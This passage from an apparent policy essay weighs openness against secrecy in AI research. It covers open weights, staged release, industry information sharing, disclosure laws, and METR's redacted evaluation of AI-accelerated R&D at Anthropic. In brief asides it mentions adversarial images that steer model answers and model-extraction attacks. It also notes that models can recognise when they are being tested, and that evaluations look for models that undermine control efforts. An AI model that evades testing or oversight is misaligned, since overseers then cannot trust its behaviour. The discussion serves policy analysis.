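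The study by Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives some idea of who can use such tools. They reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models, and found 258 that needed access to the weights. The table shows what researchers did with the weights in those 258 papers. Some papers fall into more than one category.

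| Use of the weights | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the model | 67% |
| Examining its internal workings | 27% |
| Compressing it to run more cheaply | 27% |
| Modifying it in other ways | 16% |
| Extending its general training | 8% |
| Combining it with other models | 8% |
| Testing it on different hardware | 1% |

Miller and colleagues also looked at 137 papers that used closed models. In nearly all of them, researchers only sent the model questions and studied its answers. In a few, researchers fine-tuned a model through OpenAI's paid service, but they could not see what had changed inside it. OpenAI halved the amount of data it accepted for fine-tuning during the CSET study, which shows that researchers who depend on a company's service can lose access they had planned to use.

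University researchers wrote or co-wrote 87% of the papers that needed model weights, and company researchers 50%. The two groups worked together on about 35%. American organisations contributed to about 65% of the papers and Chinese ones to 38%. Some of the research had a clear safety purpose. One team in Singapore found the layers of two models that were most important for refusing harmful requests, and edited those layers so that the models resisted attacks better. Open weights can also help attackers. Another team used them to design images that made a model give answers of the attacker's choice.

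These numbers show that academics benefit from open weights, but not that they benefit more than companies do. Universities publish most of what they learn, while a company can use an open model for years without writing a paper. The sample also includes only papers that named a model in the title or abstract and had at least two citations. It covers open models in general, so it can't show how many people used Gemma Scope or Anthropic's software.

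### The cost of making and using a tool

Interpretability tools can take a lot of compute to make. According to the blog DeepScience, Anthropic trained an autoencoder with about 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens of text. Google DeepMind said Gemma Scope took about 15% as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

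Using a finished autoencoder takes far less compute than training one. Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, the rule of thumb that Ren and colleagues use, this took about 4 × 10²³ operations, so Gemma Scope took about 6 × 10²². Running the model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, so a student who studies its activity on a million tokens needs about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly a three-millionth of what Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope. The autoencoder adds a little to this, and the student still needs the skill and time to interpret the results. Most of the models in the CSET study could probably run on one advanced chip or a small group of them.

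Some newer methods do not require building a separate tool. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied the individual neurons of open-weight models without training a second network. The neurons were generally better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text, though usually worse than detectors trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained tools at steering a model's behaviour. If these results hold for larger models, researchers with little compute will depend less on tools that large companies release and more on access to the weights.

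Releasing a trained tool helps outsiders more than it helps the developer's largest rivals. Gemma Scope's autoencoders work only with the Gemma 2 models, so a company that wants to study its own model has to train new ones. It can learn from Google DeepMind's methods but gains little from the finished autoencoders, the part a university could least afford to make. By contrast, a published explanation of why transformers work could apply to every developer's models. Researchers who worry about helping frontier developers therefore have more reason to hesitate before publishing a general insight into how models learn than before releasing a finished tool for an open model.

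## Arrangements between full publication and secrecy

Developers that do not want to publish research to everyone at once can release it later, to fewer people, or in less detail. Each choice changes who learns from it.

| Arrangement | Who learns most | What they learn | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Chosen partners, then everyone | The whole model, eventually | Everyone else, until the last stage |
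| Access through an interface | Customers and testers | How the model behaves | People who need to see inside it |
| Sharing among frontier developers | The members | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Followers, academics and the public |
| Disclosure required by law | Regulators, and the public in part | Safety plans, risk assessments and incidents | The public, where companies redact |
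| Outside evaluators | The evaluators | Internal data and what staff say about it | Everyone else, where companies redact |

### Staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version (124 million parameters) in February, followed by larger versions in May and August and the full model (1.5 billion parameters) in November. Meanwhile, four outside research groups studied how people might misuse the model and how to detect its text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the results. In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the credibility of the May version's text at 6.07 out of 10, the August version's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91. The last stage therefore added little to the danger from convincing fake text, and OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

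The two Brown University students released their copy of GPT-2 in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. Staged release delays access only until somebody else publishes an equivalent. Everybody gets the model in the end, so staging doesn't permanently favour anyone, but a nine-month delay would now be about as long as followers take to catch up. Some developers now stage access by audience instead of by model size, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Whoever chooses the audience also decides which companies get a head start.

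### Access through an interface

In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3 only through an interface that sent customers' text to the company's computers and returned the model's answers. This arrangement lets a developer block people who misuse a model and correct faults for everyone at once. A startup can build a product this way without owning any chips, but it depends on a supplier that can raise prices, withdraw the model or launch a competing product.

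Outside researchers can test how the model behaves if the developer lets them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues warned that companies' terms of service discouraged safety research, because researchers who tried to make a model misbehave could lose their accounts. They asked companies to promise not to suspend or sue good-faith researchers for this work.

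An interface can also reveal more than its owner intends. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how to recover the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. One layer is a small part of a model, and distillation is probably the greater commercial threat. But both methods let skilled rivals learn something the developer meant to withhold, while most academics still cannot study the model's internal activity.

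### Sharing among frontier developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and later joined by Amazon and Meta. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. If one member finds a prompt that makes several companies' models explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it can warn the others without telling the public.

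Antitrust law limits how much the members can share. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies can break it by exchanging information that helps them coordinate. If three developers tell one another that their next models have failed a test for help with biological weapons, each can infer that the others will release late and delay its own model without fear of losing customers. A safety regulator might welcome the delays, but companies that had secretly agreed to restrict supply would behave the same way.

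Companies that share information privately can reduce their legal risk by sharing only narrow technical facts, but those are less useful than a full account of how a company trains and monitors its models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is very difficult, socially and legally, for competitors to share detailed information privately. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and often talks to researchers at AI companies. These researchers learn about other companies' safety methods mainly from what those companies publish, which usually lacks the details they need.

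Congress could create an antitrust exemption. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from antitrust liability when they shared information to defend against cyber threats. That protection would not obviously cover sharing a test result showing that a model can help design a pathogen.

Developer-only sharing is the arrangement in the table that most clearly favours incumbents. When members warn each other about a weakness, a follower whose model shares it does not get the warning, so its customers stay exposed and its product looks less safe. Members also learn about dangerous capabilities early, and from this they can infer something about their rivals' progress. The Forum could pass on warnings to any developer whose model is at risk, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

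### Disclosure required by law

Laws can require companies to share information with people they would not choose to inform. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of risks from models they use internally.

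The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models and publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The code also includes a form for documenting models, which separates information for regulators from information for companies building on the model.

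Both systems let companies leave trade secrets out of what they publish. Under SB 53, a company that redacts a document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the original for five years, which lets an investigator ask for it later.

These duties favour incumbents less than private sharing does. Anyone can read the public documents, and the largest developers do most of the work of writing them. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about two-thirds of the computing operations that would bring a model under the California law, and that Kimi K2.5 used about a seventeenth. So even some leading models may fall below the threshold, and a follower can learn from the leaders' reports without having to publish its own. But a summary of a safety plan rarely contains enough detail for another developer to copy the method, and the public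 still has to trust the company's account of what it found.

### What METR learned at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can check a company's account against evidence the public never sees. Until recently, they mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

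In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing AI research. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, progress could become too fast for people to control.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed staff about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

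METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor close to 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

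Readers can check part of this. In a published analysis of Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that the estimate could be too high if Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, or if the acceleration applied only to tasks that a computer can grade.

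The public evidence would therefore be consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold acceleration. METR had seen more evidence, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

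METR listed the important evidence in a table showing what it could and could not discuss. The items it could not discuss included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. For example, readers learned that METR had found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating, but they could not see the analysis behind this finding. METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

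The table could not replace evidence that METR never obtained. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed this but had not reached a conclusion. Knowing the split would have helped the public judge whether safety work was keeping up with capabilities work, and publishing a rough percentage seems likely to help rivals much less than publishing a training method.

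In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders cannot tell how much METR influenced that decision.

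### More access, more redactions

Anthropic had redacted much less in METR's earlier reviews. In March 2026, METR looked at five redactions in the public version of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR thought that label was appropriate, although one of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property.

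Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under stricter terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. METR saw far more for the acceleration assessment, and Anthropic removed far more. An evaluator's right to publish is therefore a poor guide to how much the public will learn, unless we also know what the evaluator saw.

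Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access for outside evaluators as a substitute for publication. The company says it cannot share everything relevant to safety publicly, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this information and give the public their evidence and reasoning. This is better than no outside check, but the public must trust the evaluators' judgement on questions that scientists have not settled.

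To earn that trust, METR does not accept funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, though it does use free tokens (credit for running models) that the companies provide. It also disclosed that one person on the Anthropic project had discussed a job there and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. A more lasting problem is that METR needs the companies' permission to return, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

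### Negotiating what evaluators can publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working in their offices could take information to rivals.

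*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites two sources who said that until at least 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control, though one thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said those it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications, while it kept a right to review and approve reports from new evaluators as they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, but usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

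Anthropic's distinction between new and established evaluators has a practical basis, since a new evaluator may misread the data or accidentally reveal a secret. But it also gives newcomers, who have no reputation to protect them, the least freedom to criticise.

The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, because hiring and personal contact do spread knowledge between AI firms. METR (2026) tries to limit leaks with six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved can know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Reuters reported further proposals to let company employees watch the evaluators at work and to bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time. Watching the evaluators might discourage staff from speaking frankly. The bar would protect secrets, but few organisations can do this work, and one that knows several companies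 can notice when a safety practice is unusually weak.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need to talk to employees, who can explain the internal data. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

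The three researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work, and a company can apply such a rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. An outsider cannot judge which explanation is better without seeing the messages and the policies. But even a justified dismissal could make other employees reluctant to answer an evaluator's questions unless clear rules set out what they may say.

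SB 53 protects certain safety employees who alert state or federal authorities to a serious danger, or who report it to people inside the company who can deal with it. These protections do not cover outside evaluators.

OpenAI's later arrangements address some of these problems. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four evaluators (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) and includes protocols for discussions with employees, disputes and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine attempts to control them. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

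OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised OpenAI for acting voluntarily and for its choice of evaluators, but agreed that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

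### When the public and rivals need the same evidence

One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information evaluators need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the laboratories consider crucial intellectual property. For example, a redacted passage might show that a developer now uses AI to write most of its training problems, that this has halved the cost of each improvement, and that the remaining limit is the time people take to check the problems. The public could use this to judge whether progress would keep accelerating, but a rival could also use it to decide what to work on next.

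A rival would benefit most from the passage if it already had the staff and compute to act on it. A university group could use the passage to question METR's conclusion, but not to train a competing model. Publishing it would therefore help the strongest rivals commercially while improving everyone's understanding of the danger. Redacting it would protect the developer's lead but leave the public with only METR's conclusion.

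Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then copy one another's safety practices, and scientists who don't profit from AI could help set safety standards. Readers could also judge whether the evaluators were competent or too friendly to the company. Cotra accepts that evidence will never be completely open. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

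Cotra's argument is strong for evidence about safety practices, since society gains if rivals copy them. It is weaker for evidence about how to make AI research faster. If rivals used that evidence to speed up, publication could add to the danger the report was meant to reveal, much as a warning does in Ding's model.

The company also should not be the only judge of which evidence is too useful to rivals. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that companies can use real concerns about trade secrets to hide choices that benefit them at the public's expense. They mainly discuss systems that make decisions about people, such as job applicants, but the incentive is similar here. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made its redactions, which is a good reason to have somebody else check them, though it doesn't show that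 Anthropic hid anything because of the sale.

### Delay, summaries and disclosure to government

Delay works best for evidence that stops being useful to rivals before it stops being useful to the public. If a frontier rival would discover a method within four months anyway, publishing it after six does the developer little harm. Scientists could still use the evidence to check how good METR's judgement had been. But if Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, a six-month delay covers as much progress as a year used to. The public would then learn too late to influence decisions about the current models. Delay therefore suits methods and past data better than urgent warnings.

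A summary can be published immediately, but its writer decides what to emphasise. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up the company's work considerably, though less than twofold. The private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate but did not show how close it was to the twofold threshold.

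Readers would have learned more from a number with a range, and it would have given rivals little they could use. Companies can sometimes publish the data too. Mowshowitz notes that after announcing its pilot, OpenAI released figures on its models' perplexity over time. Such figures show how fast models are improving but not how to improve them.

Governments can be shown evidence that is not published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full evidence. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) This would let elected officials act on the evidence without giving it to rivals. But officials could leak it, and voters would still have to trust the officials' interpretation.

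Cofone and Strandburg propose giving different information to different audiences and making companies justify their secrecy. For AI evaluations, a regulator could read the unredacted report and require the company to explain how each redacted passage would help a competitor. The regulator could then allow the redaction, set a date for publication, or require a less detailed version. Rivals would lose an opportunity to learn, but a company could not redact something merely because it was embarrassing.

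Most regulators would need more expertise to do this well. METR has a contract to help the European AI Office with methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and the UK's AI Security Institute helps fund METR. Companies and governments are therefore asking the same small group of specialists for help. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement on behalf of METR that called the organisation "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. The statement said METR was struggling to read and respond to all the companies' safety claims.

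### Giving outsiders more capacity

Publishing more evidence would not solve that problem, because outsiders also need compute and staff to analyse what they can access. Suppose a developer publishes a method for detecting when AI agents hide what they are doing, and testing it properly costs $100,000 in compute and engineers' time. If only 2 of 20 interested university groups can afford the test, the other 18 gain little from a longer paper. A fund of $1.8 million would pay for all 18 to run the test. It would not increase the capacity of frontier developers, which could already afford the test.

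Public computers can supply some of this. Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, equivalent to about 0.3% of the compute that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of that year. At 40% of its top speed, it would need about eight hours to do as many operations as Google DeepMind used for Gemma Scope, and nearly a year to match the estimate for GPT-5. Public compute on this scale could let academics build interpretability tools and repeat many safety experiments, but not compete at the frontier. SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster in California, but building it depends on later funding.

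Companies can provide compute more quickly, as Anthropic did when it gave METR free tokens. But a researcher who depends on a company for compute may hesitate to criticise that company, which can stop providing the compute. Grants that researchers spend on commercial cloud services avoid some of that pressure, although part of the money goes to Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Outsiders also need people who know how frontier models are built. Bell's engineers taught other companies to make transistors, and AI developers could lend staff to teach smaller developers or public laboratories a safety method, including the know-how that a paper leaves out. These staff would need clear rules about what they could discuss. The largest companies might later hire the people whom the staff had trained, but long-term public funding could help evaluators keep them.

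Extra computing power and staff are most useful for research on published methods and open models. Even a university with thousands of chips and excellent staff could not check METR's main conclusion about Anthropic, because the evidence it would need is redacted.
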